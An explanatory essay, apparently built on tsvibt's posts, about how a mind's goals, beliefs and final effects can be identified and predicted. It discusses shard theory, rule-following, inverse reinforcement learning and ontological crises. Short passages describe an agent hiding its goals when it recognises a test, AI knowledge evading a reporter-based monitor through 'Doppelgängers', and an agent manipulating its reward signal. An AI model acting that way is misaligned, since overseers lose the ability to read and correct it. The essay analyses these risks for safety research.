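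The June essay therefore distinguishes the element that states the goal (the *telopheme*), the structure that makes the statement effective (the *telophore*), and the process that builds both (the *telotect*). All three names come from *telos*, the Greek word for an end or purpose.

In the valley, the utility function specifies the goal. If we included everything else in the agent that makes this specification effective, an outsider would have to understand the whole agent. tsvibt wants to include only the smallest set of elements that would be enough. For example, an outsider needs to know that the agent's world-model correctly predicts the results of possible actions, but doesn't need to know everything in it.

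They can sometimes know this from how the agent learns. Suppose it starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that the valley floods every spring. If the valley does flood, the soil is 80% likely to be wet in May, and if it doesn't, 20% likely. Each wet May multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Three in a row raise the odds of flooding from 1:9 to 64:9, or a probability of about 88%. An outsider who knows that the agent updates in this way can expect it to find out about floods without following any of the calculations. In the same way, we can know that a sound theorem-proving program will reach only conclusions that follow from its axioms, without knowing what those conclusions will be.

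An agent's decision rule can't determine its final effects alone, because the rule needs a world-model to turn a goal into actions. Sometimes the structure that determines these effects extends beyond the mind. If a person can rewrite any part of a powerful mind, its goal stays effective only as long as that person leaves the goal alone, so an explanation of the mind's final effects has to include the person.

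tsvibt considers a strange case in which the agent's utility function is encrypted. The agent's own machinery can decode it, so the valley still becomes a forest. But an outsider who reads the function learns nothing from it, and can't write a new one without first learning how the agent will decode it. Does it still count as a statement of the goal? The essay leaves this open. The encrypted function is small and nothing overrides it, so it does determine the effects. It fails only as a means for the outsider to predict or choose them. If human brains contain anything like a utility function, it is presumably in a form like this, since nobody has ever read one.

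Another example is an agent that replaces its own decision rule. At first it follows *causal decision theory*, which recommends whichever action will cause the best results. Suppose it may one day get stranded in a desert, where the only passing driver can tell how it makes decisions. The driver will rescue it only if it would pay her once they reached town. A rescue is worth 1,000 to the agent and paying costs 100. Under causal decision theory it would not pay, because it would already be safe and paying would bring it no benefit. The driver would foresee this and leave it there, so it would get 0. Causal decision theory therefore recommends that the agent switch beforehand to a rule under which it would pay, because the switch would cause the driver to rescue it and it would end up with 900.

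The agent's utility function is the same before and after it removes the old rule. According to tsvibt, the old rule can't have been part of what made the goal effective in the long run, because the agent removed the rule by following it. The old rule belongs to the process that built the final arrangement. The same is at least mostly true of the biological evolution that produced humans.

The boundary between the building process and the finished structure is often unclear, as when a group of people invent democracy and then set it up. A mind's history can also be one of its reasons for wanting something, even though a mind with the same finished structure is supposed to want the same thing however it developed. For example, a person may want children partly because they know how their species evolved and want to see more of themselves in humanity.

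A goal's meaning may also depend on the agent's history. We could predict what the valley agent will do without knowing its history, but on a theory like Millikan's, we would need that history to say that its goal is a *lake*.

### Can the goal be separated from the rest?

Humans may have no element that states their final goal, but tsvibt suspects that nearly all minds have the supporting structure, which forms as a mind becomes more coherent. For example, a person may have a drive to protect their children before they have any. When a child is born, the drive gains a definite object and becomes a goal.

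In a later edit, tsvibt partly withdraws this example, reasoning that such a drive is itself a kind of preference about which preferences to form. If so, it belongs partly to the statement of the goal and partly to the structure that makes the goal effective. In another edit, tsvibt adds that a mind may also have preferences about how to resolve ambiguities in its goals, and that if those preferences draw on the whole mind, the idea of a separate goal statement is "just confused".

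In the comments, a reader suggested that some goals, such as democracy, autonomy and justice, constrain the mind that pursues them. tsvibt replied that this showed the concepts "don't really work", because liking a process or a quality of mind is as much a value as liking an outcome. The agent in the desert could replace its decision rule because it cared only about what happened to it. But someone who values making up their own mind would give up part of what they value by handing all their decisions to a wiser adviser.

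An example in the same discussion concerns where in a blueberry picker the value they place on blueberries is located. Presumably it isn't in their hands, yet someone with very small hands would have developed different circuits for picking and would correct mistakes differently. The picker's visual system has also become good at finding blueberries. tsvibt argues that we can't simply exclude these parts as means of serving some deeper value. To value blueberries, a person has to be able to refer to them, and they learned to do that by looking at them and picking them. They needed some means of picking, though other hands would have worked just as well.

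A small element of a mind could state a goal even if the meanings of its terms depended on the whole mind. "Bring me blueberries" is a short instruction, however much someone has to know to understand it. This is a possible reply to the argument that no small element can contain a goal because goals depend on reference, and reference depends on much of the mind. If the reply is right, an outsider could change the goal by changing only that small element, but would have to understand much more of the mind to know what to write.

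### Many influences instead of one goal

The April essay leaves open what kind of thing determines a mind's final effects. It could be something like a utility function stored in a box, but tsvibt also mentions a virtue that a mind keeps to, a self-reinforcing tendency, deliberation in an internal parliament, and a centre of control that keeps handing over to another. The answer may well differ between minds. *We are confused about agency* compares agency to biological life, which has some general principles, such as evolution, but widely varied mechanisms.

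Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed *shard theory*, one of the best-known alternatives to a single goal. In their theory, human values are *shards*, which are influences on decisions that form through experiences of reward and become active in certain contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time the person develops a shard that favours spending time with friends.

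Turner, who posts as turntrout, would say that someone values doing well at school if, in a range of contexts, something in them favours plans that lead to learning and good grades. The person need not rank every possible world by its grades, and whatever favours those plans may have no effect in other contexts, such as on a beach in August.

This has an advantage over a utility function, which has to give every outcome the right number because an agent that searches hard enough will find any outcome whose number is too high. An influence that favours sweets doesn't need to be as exact, because many different plans lead to sweets. turntrout adds that values direct the search for plans, rather than being a target that another part of the mind tries to score highly on. Someone who loves their friends doesn't usually look for whatever strange object would most strongly set off their feelings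 of friendship.

If shard theory is right, then to predict a person's final effects, an outsider would need to know which influences, or shards, the person has, which situations activate them, and which situations the person will meet. The theory also lacks an exact method for finding shards in a brain or a network.

The influences may also not stay balanced. Suppose one favours health and can plan ahead, while another favours sweets but becomes active only at the sight of a sweetshop. The first can choose a route that avoids the shop. The second then gets no more rewards and gradually weakens. The influence that feels strongest need not win. A smoker's craving may be stronger than their wish to quit on most evenings, but the wish can still win because it is the one that guides their planning.

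In a later discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one participant judged that the theory describes animals and current language models fairly well, and adult humans less well. The theory does not rule out that a more intelligent system would become more coherent and end up pursuing whichever goals had won the competition. Another participant had made the same criticism before, but was no longer sure it counted against the theory, because some summaries of shard theory predict that the more agent-like shards will take over. If they do, shard theory is mainly an explanation of how a mind might come to have a single goal, rather than an alternative to the idea that it has one.

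In a slightly different picture, the influences settle each decision together, like a parliament. *managed vs unmanaged agency*, a 2026 post, led to a long argument about whether human minds work this way. One participant reported that some of their drives vote for going to bed because they are tired, some because tomorrow needs to go well, and others vote against it because going to sleep makes tomorrow come. Suppose these votes have strengths of 3, 2 and −4. If the mind adds them up, the total is 1 and the person goes to bed. If only the strongest vote counts, they stay up. The rule for combining votes can therefore matter as much as any of the drives, and an outsider might influence the mind's decisions more by changing the rule than by changing a drive.

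Other participants thought goals mostly take turns. In their view, a person has one planning system with something like a slot for a goal, and different goals occupy the slot at different times. Goals compete for the slot in the background, but they don't plan against each other. One participant with a background in computational neuroscience said the evidence for this is indirect but fairly consistent. Both sides agreed that much happens in parallel, so they may disagree mainly about how much of it should be called planning.

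*Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* (2026) develops the idea of a slot. It contrasts an agent that has a "goal-shaped hole" with a goal that needs machinery to pursue it, much as a virus needs a cell to reproduce. If human goals are like this, the machinery doesn't belong to any of them. Changing the goal now in the slot would affect the next hour or so, while whatever determines which goal comes next would have much more influence over a lifetime.

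It also matters whether a goal stops influencing behavior when it should. In an example from *managed vs unmanaged agency*, someone who wants caffeine sets out to get coffee, finds the machine broken and decides to have tea. Their goal of getting coffee should then stop affecting what they do. If it kept steering them toward a coffee shop, someone who knew only that they wanted caffeine would make the wrong prediction.

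A virtue would determine a mind's effects in another way, by ruling out some actions. It might be easy to know about and hard to override, but leave most of the mind's final effects undetermined. For example, a lawyer who knows that a witness always tells the truth can be sure the witness won't lie, but can't use this to choose the verdict, which depends on what the witness saw. For some purposes this could be enough, as when the outsider cares more about what the mind will never do than about what it will achieve.

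Some minds may have no small group of elements that determines their effects. tsvibt observes that talk of "values" and "intents", along with the study of decision theory, encourages the feeling that such a group must exist. That is a reason to look for such elements, but only weak evidence that they exist.

### Are any effects final?

A mind that alternates between conflicting goals might never achieve anything lasting. Suppose one goal is to have a forest in a valley and another is to have a lake there. The mind floods the forest whenever it switches to the second goal, then drains the lake and replants the trees when it switches back. Neither the forest nor the lake is a final effect, since the mind undoes both.

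The reader who objected that no effect is reversible if all moments of time are equally real also distrusted "final" effects because everything may eventually dissolve into the same disorder, whatever any mind has done. The reader suggested asking instead for a rough description of a mind's effects across space and time.

tsvibt (2023) replied that "reversible" refers to whatever order is relevant to how some things determine others, which needn't be physical time. tsvibt conceded that the word needs more explanation, but held that until someone shows otherwise, people should take it on faith that the obvious intuition has some basis.

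This doesn't address the point about disorder, which has a fairly simple answer. If the forest disappears in a trillion years because the stars have burned out, the mind hasn't undone it, so the forest can still count as a final effect in the sense that matters here. The reader's suggestion works better for the mind that keeps changing the valley back and forth. We could describe the valley over a thousand years as forest about half the time and lake the other half, and an outsider could try to change those proportions even if neither state ever lasted.

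## How well do present accounts predict a mind's effects, and where do they fall short?

A mind's final effects, such as whether a valley ends up as forest or lake, may take a thousand years to appear. An observer therefore has to predict them from what the mind has done so far or from what they can learn about its parts, but this evidence usually fits more than one prediction.

### Plus or quus?

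In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke imagined someone who has done many additions, all with numbers smaller than 57. They now work out 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic tells them that the answer should be 5, because by "+" they have always meant *quus*:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All the person's past answers fit quus as well as addition. The sceptic asks what fact about the person made "+" mean addition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic doesn't doubt the person's memory or deny that 125 is the sum of the two numbers. The person might reply that they learned to add by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them. But perhaps by "count" they meant *quount*, which agrees with counting for small heaps but not for large ones.

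A quus-like rule could fit all the honeybees' past dances just as well as Millikan's rule does, but give new dances different meanings. This is a problem for any theory that derives meaning from past use.

A common reply is that the person was disposed to answer 125 all along, even though nobody had asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) points out that some numbers are too long for anyone to grasp in a lifetime. A function that matches addition for all the shorter numbers and then gives 5 would fit all of a person's dispositions. Simon Blackburn answers that a person could have a disposition that covers sums they will never reach, just as a glass is disposed to break on the star Alpha Centauri although it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, whereas the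 person might need a brain the size of the universe. With that brain they would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean they now have the potential to become world champion.

Mistakes are another difficulty, as they were for conceptual role semantics. Someone who always forgets to carry, and so says that 19 + 19 is 28, would count as correctly computing a different function. Jared Warren proposes counting only what people do when they are sober, rested and so on. The encyclopedia's reply is that someone who reliably gives the sum in these conditions could still mean a quus-like function and be reliably wrong. It is hard to see how to exclude this possibility without building what the person means into the definition of normal conditions.

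David Lewis thought what a person means depends partly on facts outside the person. Cases of adding are all alike in a way that cases of "quadding" are not, so addition is a more natural thing to mean. He would say the same about "green" and "grue", which applies to things that are green until some date and blue afterwards. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both colours and mathematical functions.

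Both replies seem better as guides to prediction than as theories of meaning. An observer who knows that the person adds column by column and carries can predict the answer 125, because nothing in this procedure changes at 57. The sceptic can reinterpret every step, but the steps will still produce 125. An observer who has seen only the answers has to rely on something like Lewis's preference for natural functions, which sometimes fails. For example, many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they handled dates correctly for decades and then treated 2000 as 1900.

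### Which beliefs go with which goals?

Suppose Ann and Ben are each choosing between a bet that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays £8 if it stays dry. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 50%, and she values a pound at 1 whatever the weather. Ben thinks the chance is 80%. He will spend his winnings on ice cream, which he enjoys only a quarter as much in the rain, so he values a pound at 0.25 if it rains and 1 if it stays dry. Later, a forecaster they both trust tells them the chance of rain is 50%.

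| | £10 if it rains | £8 if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, before the forecast | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 |
| Ben, before the forecast | 0.8 × 10 × 0.25 = 2 | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 |
| Ann, after the forecast | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 |
| Ben, after the forecast | 0.5 × 10 × 0.25 = 1.25 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 |

Before the forecast, they both choose the bet on rain. They would also agree about any other pair of bets like these, because Ben's totals are always 0.4 times Ann's. After the forecast, Ben switches and Ann doesn't. Someone who had watched them bet for years would have seen no sign that they would differ.

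Decision theorists have *representation theorems* that rule out such cases only by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever else happens, which isn't true for Ben. A typical theorem applies to anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions, such as that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Under the assumption about prizes, exactly one set of probabilities, and one set of utilities apart from the choice of scale, will reproduce those preferences when options are ranked by expected utility. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* gives a general recipe for cases like Ben's. If you multiply the probability of each state of the world by a positive number chosen for that state, divide the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, the preferences stay the same. Using 4 for rain and 1 for dry weather turns Ann's beliefs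 and utilities into Ben's.

In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Zynda points out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we assume that people maximise expected utility. For example, we could replace every probability with its square, as long as the person's decision rule takes the square root before using it. Someone who thinks rain is as likely as not would then have a degree of belief of 0.25 in rain and 0.25 in dry weather, which don't add up to 1. This looks like the same state of mind on a different scale, and *Realism and representations in decision theory* proposes an account of when two such descriptions are equivalent. Ann and Ben are a more serious case because they behave differently after the forecast. Meacham and Weisberg conclude that representation theorems cannot tell us what degrees of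 belief and utilities are.

Computer scientists face a similar problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where they infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, even perfect data about an expert's behaviour leave part of the reward undetermined. Suppose we add 5 points whenever a robot enters the kitchen and subtract 5 whenever it leaves. If later points count as much as earlier ones, these points cancel out for a robot that ends up where it started, so they give it no reason to change its route.

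The best reply is to watch the agent in more varied situations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that observing an agent in sufficiently different environments can be enough to predict it in a new one, even if some of the reward stays unknown. Beliefs are also easier to infer if the observer already knows the agent's utilities. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a method that gradually varies the situation until the agent's choice switches. For instance, before the forecast Ben doesn't mind whether he gets £10 if it rains or £10 if it stays dry. Someone who knew how much he enjoys ice cream in the rain could infer that he thinks rain is 80% likely.

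These methods assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or that the observer knows how it falls short. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Any reward function will fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Someone who walks to an ice cream shop may want ice cream and plan well, or hate ice cream and plan as badly as possible. They may also want nothing and have a planner that makes them walk there anyway. More observation doesn't help, because these explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation.

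Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. By this measure, the explanation that the person hates ice cream is about as simple as the explanation that they like it, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds only a few symbols to the program. The explanation that the person wants nothing is among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that the sensible explanation is longer because it must include many details about human irrationality. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

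(These results depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol, but one would have to know the right explanation to do it.)

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

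For prediction, this result matters most when a mind is still improving. All the explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the planner stays the same, but their predictions differ if the person gets better at planning. The ice cream lover would find a quicker way to the shop, and the ice cream hater would stop going.

### Early steps that many goals share

Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to want a forest in the valley or a lake. If there is a 95% chance that it will start by buying the land in either case, seeing the purchase leaves the odds at 1:1. The agent then surveys the ground, raises money and hires workers, and the odds barely move. It already owns the valley when it orders ten thousand saplings, which is fifty times as likely if it wants a forest and raises the odds to about 50:1.

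Knowledge, resources and continued existence are useful for almost any goal. Writers on AI call this *instrumental convergence*. Because of it, we can't easily tell from an agent's early behavior what its final goal is, or even whether it has one of its own. For example, a steward who plans to hand the valley over to someone else would also survey it and raise money.

A final goal that shows so little in behaviour may also be hard to change. tsvibt warns that people who try to delete an AI's final goals may mostly change how it pursues intermediate goals, while the final goals stay hidden.

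An observer can get round this by offering the agent choices in which the shared steps are useless. For example, the observer could offer it a finished lake that it can't sell or use for anything else, and see whether it is interested. Moving the coin in the video game was a similar test. Such tests work less well if the agent recognises them and has a reason to hide what it wants. An agent that wants a lake might plant a few trees if it thinks it would otherwise lose the valley.

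Because different goals can share steps, someone who doesn't know what the agent wants can still expect it to buy the land.

### Several elements for the same thing

A person may know where an ice cream shop is in two ways, as an address they could tell a visitor and as a habit of turning left at the church. If an experimenter erased their memory of the address, they could no longer give directions, but they would still get there when they went for ice cream. tsvibt calls elements like this memory and habit *conceptual Doppelgängers*. They deal with the same thing, perhaps in different ways, and the mind may never have connected them. An observer who perfectly understands only one of them may still be wrong about what the mind can do.

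In the post on the hermeneutic net, tsvibt uses this idea in an imaginary argument between Ḥaḥam and Rasha, named after the wise and wicked sons in the Passover Haggadah. Ḥaḥam wants to make AI safe by making it honest. People would ask the AI what each plan would lead to and reject any whose results they didn't like. Rasha replies that unless the AI is already looking for plans that people would like, they will have to reject all of them, and the AI will be safe only because it does nothing.

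Ḥaḥam suggests asking the AI what it is trying to do, so that people can correct its search and not just its plans. To get honest answers, he would train a second system, a reporter, to read facts out of the first one's internal states. Rasha accepts that this could work for facts like the position of the cheese in a maze, because people can check them. But an AI is useful because it understands things that people don't, and people can't train a reporter on those things by checking its reports.

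Ḥaḥam hopes that accurate reporting is a simple enough idea for the reporter to extend it to new cases. Rasha doubts this, and asks him to imagine explaining a game between two grandmasters to a beginner who knows about attacking and defending single pieces. One player is weakening the other's pawn chain, a diagonal line of pawns in which each protects the next. The reporter could list which pawn defends which and what would happen if each moved, but a useful list would amount to teaching the beginner what a pawn chain is.

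Rasha's last objection concerns what happens if people delete everything in the AI that the reporter identifies as knowledge of how humans work, so that the AI can't manipulate them. If that knowledge was useful to the AI, it is likely to develop Doppelgängers, which are other elements that do the same job but that the reporter doesn't recognise as being about humans. The more often people delete what the reporter identifies, the more the surviving elements will be ones that it misses.

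tsvibt thinks that Ḥaḥam started from a better idea than the one he ended up with. When a person is honest, the one who speaks is also the one who sees and makes the plans, so nothing that guides the plans is left out. This requires a mind that is unified enough to believe a thing or not, and that acts accordingly in every case. Such honesty might rule out Doppelgängers altogether, but a separate reporter doesn't provide it. Nor do most people, if the habit of turning left at the church is anything to go by.

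A more practical reply is to change an element and see whether the behaviour persists. If the person still gets to the shop without the address, something else must also be guiding them. This is how Li and colleagues found that editing one layer of their Othello network wasn't enough to change its behaviour. But this test can only reveal elements that are active during the experiment. If the person had a third way to find the shop that they used only in fog, an experimenter working on clear days would miss it.

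### Goals that are mixed with understanding

A violinist who wants to play a slow movement well has to hear the difference between a phrase that holds together and one that drags. This ability is part of her knowledge of music, but it also sets the standard she is trying to meet. If an injury took it away, she might still practise every day, but she would be satisfied with different results.

Knowing a mind's goal isn't always enough to predict how it will use what it learns. Better hearing, for example, would change what the violinist counts as success. Her goal may also be hard to write down. tsvibt observes that if an agent's picture of the world is partly inexplicit, its utility function must be too, since the function has to refer to that picture.

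tsvibt doubts that it would help to stop talking about goals. If a mind chooses actions by their results, something must determine which results it favours, and anyone trying to explain the mind will have to reintroduce it under another name. tsvibt compares this to Greenspun's tenth rule, a programmers' joke that any complicated enough program in certain languages contains a slow and faulty version of half of the language Lisp.

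The best evidence on the other side comes from simpler wants. Robinson and Berridge's rats suddenly wanted salt without learning anything new about it, so what an animal wants can change while most of what it knows stays the same. No one has shown that anything like the violinist's standard can change in this way.

### The case for prediction

People predict one another fairly well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the usual method the *intentional stance*. We treat something as if it had beliefs and goals, and expect it to do what would be sensible given those. Someone playing a chess computer can expect it to take an undefended queen without knowing anything about its program.

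Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a bear, which hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us guess how bears will respond to a changing climate, whatever goes on in their heads. But it could mislead us in a warm winter with no food, when the bear will hibernate only if it responds to the lack of food rather than to the temperature. If cold and food shortages have always come together, we can't tell from past winters which one it responds to.

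Looking inside the system should help in cases like this. Geiger and colleagues hold that a good explanation of intelligent behaviour helps to predict what a system will do in new circumstances. They cite a 2023 study by Nanda and others as evidence that some networks first memorise answers, then begin to succeed on new examples as they gradually replace the memorised answers with a general method. With plus and quus, an observer who found a method of addition inside such a network would have good reason to expect the answer 125, while one who found a table of memorised sums would not.

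Geiger and colleagues suggest looking for simple, general methods, since people and networks both seem to favour simplicity when they learn. This doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because simplicity may be a good guide to what a system will do next even if we can't use it to divide the causes of that behaviour into a goal and a planner. Geiger and colleagues also accept that to predict what a system will do after it has learned more, we need to know how it learns as well as which method it uses now.

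Sometimes an observer can predict the result without predicting the steps. A perfect chess program in a winning position will win, even if nobody can guess its next move. Computers play perfectly in endgames with seven pieces or fewer, where some wins take more than 500 moves and even grandmasters can't see why the moves work. A human champion will almost certainly beat a beginner, even though the champion's best ideas surprise everyone.

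The prediction about the program is so secure because the observer knows exactly what the program is searching for and the program can only move chess pieces. An agent that wanted to win and could act outside the game might distract its opponent or unplug the clock. The observer could still predict that it would win, but not what else it would do.

Knowing an AI's goal and its entire record isn't always enough to predict its choices. Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI choosing between two treatments. It wants as many patients as possible to recover, and it has correctly learned that treatment A works for 60% of them and treatment B for 40%. The patients then start taking another drug, which gives all of them a level of blood pressure that only 40% had before. The data show how patients do if they already have this blood pressure, but not how the others would do if a drug gave it to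 them. The data therefore fit a world-model in which A now works for 80% of patients and B for 20%, but also one in which A works for 40% and B for 80%. An observer can't tell which of these models the AI has, and so can't tell which treatment it will choose.

The observer can do better if the new condition was common before. Suppose instead that 90% of patients already had this blood pressure. On treatment A, 80% of all patients both had it and recovered, compared with 30% on treatment B. Even if the remaining 10% would all recover on B and none on A, A would work for 80% of patients and B for 40%. An AI that has learned these figures won't choose B.

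This guarantee weakens if the AI pursues something that only tends to go along with recovery, and it disappears if the observer doesn't know how the two are related. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that knows the causes of something in its environment have changed, when nobody has specified how. They prove that in this case its past behaviour does not rule out any choice.

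## What happens to meanings and goals when a mind's concepts change?

The householder who stopped believing in phlogiston still burns the same materials, but now thinks of them as high in something that oxidises quickly. The two theories give almost opposite accounts of a fire, since in the new one a burning log takes oxygen from the air instead of releasing phlogiston into it.

This is an *ontological change*, a change in the basic kinds of thing that a mind takes the world to contain. The householder still wants a warm house, and that wish still guides the choice of fuel in the same way. tsvibt describes such cases with a formula adapted from Sam Eisenstat, in which C(X, Y) means that X controls Y. C(X, Y) holds before the change and C(X, Z) holds afterwards, where X and C are "somehow the same" but Y and Z differ. Here X is the wish for warmth, Y is the householder's thinking about phlogiston,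 and Z is their thinking about oxidation.

The formula doesn't explain what makes X the same. The householder's case was easy because they could feel whether the house was warm and wanted phlogiston only to warm it. A collector who wanted a jar of pure phlogiston for its own sake would have had to give up that goal or adopt a different one.

### One word, two quantities

Chemists dropped the word "phlogiston", but physicists kept the word "mass" when Einstein's theory replaced Newton's. Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, argued that the meaning of "mass" changed, because Newton's mass is conserved, whereas Einstein's can turn into energy.

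Kuhn argued that Newton's laws don't follow from Einstein's, even as a special case for speeds far below that of light. The equations derived for those speeds look like Newton's, but the *m* in them still stands for Einstein's mass, and we would have to change what it stands for to turn them into Newton's laws. So in his view the derivation doesn't support the usual objection that the two theories can't really conflict. It does show why a driver can safely act as if the universe were Newtonian, but a similar argument justifies teaching surveyors that the sun goes round the earth, which is useful for their work even though it conflicts with modern astronomy.

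Kuhn later gave a narrower account of *incommensurability*. On this account, two theories are incommensurable if no common language allows a full translation of both. By full translation, he meant replacing each expression in one language with an expression in the other in a way that always preserves truth. People might still learn both theories, as historians of chemistry do.

Relativity in fact offers two quantities that Newton's followers could have meant by "mass". A body's *rest mass*, *m*, does not depend on its speed. Its *relativistic mass* is its momentum divided by its velocity, which lecture notes from NYU give as

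*m*_R = *m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *v* is the body's speed and *c* is the speed of light. For a car at 30 metres per second, the two differ by about five parts in a thousand million million, so no Newtonian could have noticed. For a body with a rest mass of 1 kg travelling at 60% of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is 1.25 kg.

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field asked which of these the Newtonians had been talking about. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answered that their word "partially refers" to both and doesn't determinately refer to either.

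A Newtonian would have accepted the sentence "Speeding a body up leaves its mass unchanged". It is true of rest mass but false of relativistic mass, which in the example rises from 1 kg to 1.25 kg. If nothing determines which quantity "mass" stood for, then whether the sentence was true is also undetermined. We can't make it true by deciding that the Newtonians must have meant rest mass, because they also held that momentum is mass times velocity, and at high speeds that is true only of relativistic mass.

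Most of what they said is unaffected. "A cannonball has more mass than a musket ball" is true on either reading, at least at any speed a cannon can produce. Field makes the same point about an older term in a later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Before Newton, nobody distinguished mass from weight, and at the surface of the earth the thing with more mass almost always weighs more. So when people called one thing "heavier than" another, they could have meant either. But a 6 kg rock on the moon has more mass than a 2 kg rock on earth and weighs only about half as much, and Field thinks there is no fact about which is heavier in the pre-Newtonian sense. He considers saying that "heavier than" stood for nothing before Newton, but that would mean nobody then ever said anything true by calling one thing heavier than another, which is hard to believe.

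Some philosophers think such cases are less common than this suggests. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that the definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise but argues that this doesn't normally make their reference indeterminate. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* argues that words for natural kinds could come to refer to something else when theories change, but that nobody has conclusively shown that they do.

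Steve Leeds accepts Field's account of older words but denies that our own words could be indeterminate in this way. Field replies that we all admit our present theories may be false, and that false theories often turn out to contain indeterminate terms. Physicists already expect some of the quantities in Einstein's theory of gravity to make no sense at very small scales, but don't yet know what should replace them. If Field is right, a mind can have beliefs and goals that are unsettled in ways it can't yet notice.

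### Translating a goal

An agent with an unsettled goal still has to decide what to do, whereas an unsettled belief about mass may never matter to anyone. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a hypothetical artificial agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on how atoms move. It then replaces its physics with quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The agent can now predict the world better but cannot work out how good any outcome would be. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

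Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because those inputs stay the same whatever the agent thinks is causing them. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the programmers want changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes that the agent may try to manipulate.

De Blanc instead translates the goal, using something rather like the manual that Kuhn ruled out. The paper considers only models with a finite number of hidden states. After each act, the world enters a new state, with probabilities that depend on the act and the previous state. The agent then gets a sensor reading, with probabilities that depend on the new state. The translation is a function φ that takes each state *s* of the new model to one or more states *o* of the old one, with probabilities that add up to 1. If *U*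 gives the old utilities, the new ones are

*U*′(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × *U*(*o*).

So if a new state translates as 70% an old state worth 10 and 30% an old state worth 0, it is worth 7.

To find φ, de Blanc looks for the closest match between the structures of the two models, ignoring what anyone calls the states. This requires a second function, φ⁻¹, from the old model to the new, which need not be an exact inverse. Suppose the agent wants to know what moving left would do. It can ask the new model directly. It can also translate its present state into the old model, predict the result there and translate that back. With a good pair of functions, the two routes give nearly the same prediction for every act. The same should hold when the agent starts from the old model, and the predicted sensor readings should match as well. The method therefore looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

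Σₓ D(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + D(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ D(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹).

*T*ˣ is a table of the probabilities of moving between states after act *x*, and *A* is a table of the probabilities of sensor readings. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is 0 when they are identical. (The printed formula has an extra φ or φ⁻¹ in each of the sensor terms. This looks like a slip, since the tables would then generally be the wrong sizes to multiply.)

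De Blanc tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. A program started from random values, improved them step by step, and kept the best result of ten runs. That result matched each end with the same end and split the new middle place about equally between the two old middle ones. The right-hand end therefore kept its utility of 1, and every other place had a utility of 0.

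Most people would give this answer. But in the old model, the right-hand end was also the fourth place from the left, and the agent's goal didn't specify which of these mattered. De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, the agent might stand one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than it expected. The method chooses the end because the agent can see it, not because the agent ever preferred ends to fourth places.

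### Two maps that fit equally well

Sometimes the structure of the models doesn't favour one answer. Imagine a sealed box with a button and a light that is always green. In an agent's old model, the box is either charged or uncharged. Pressing the button switches it between the two, and waiting changes nothing. The agent gives "charged" a utility of 1 and "uncharged" 0. Its new model has no charge in it, only a wheel in the box that spins left or right. Pressing the button reverses the wheel, and waiting changes nothing. According to the new model, the wheel is currently spinning left. Should the agent press the button?

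| | If spinning left is "charged" | If spinning left is "uncharged" |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 |
| Press the button | 0 | 1 |

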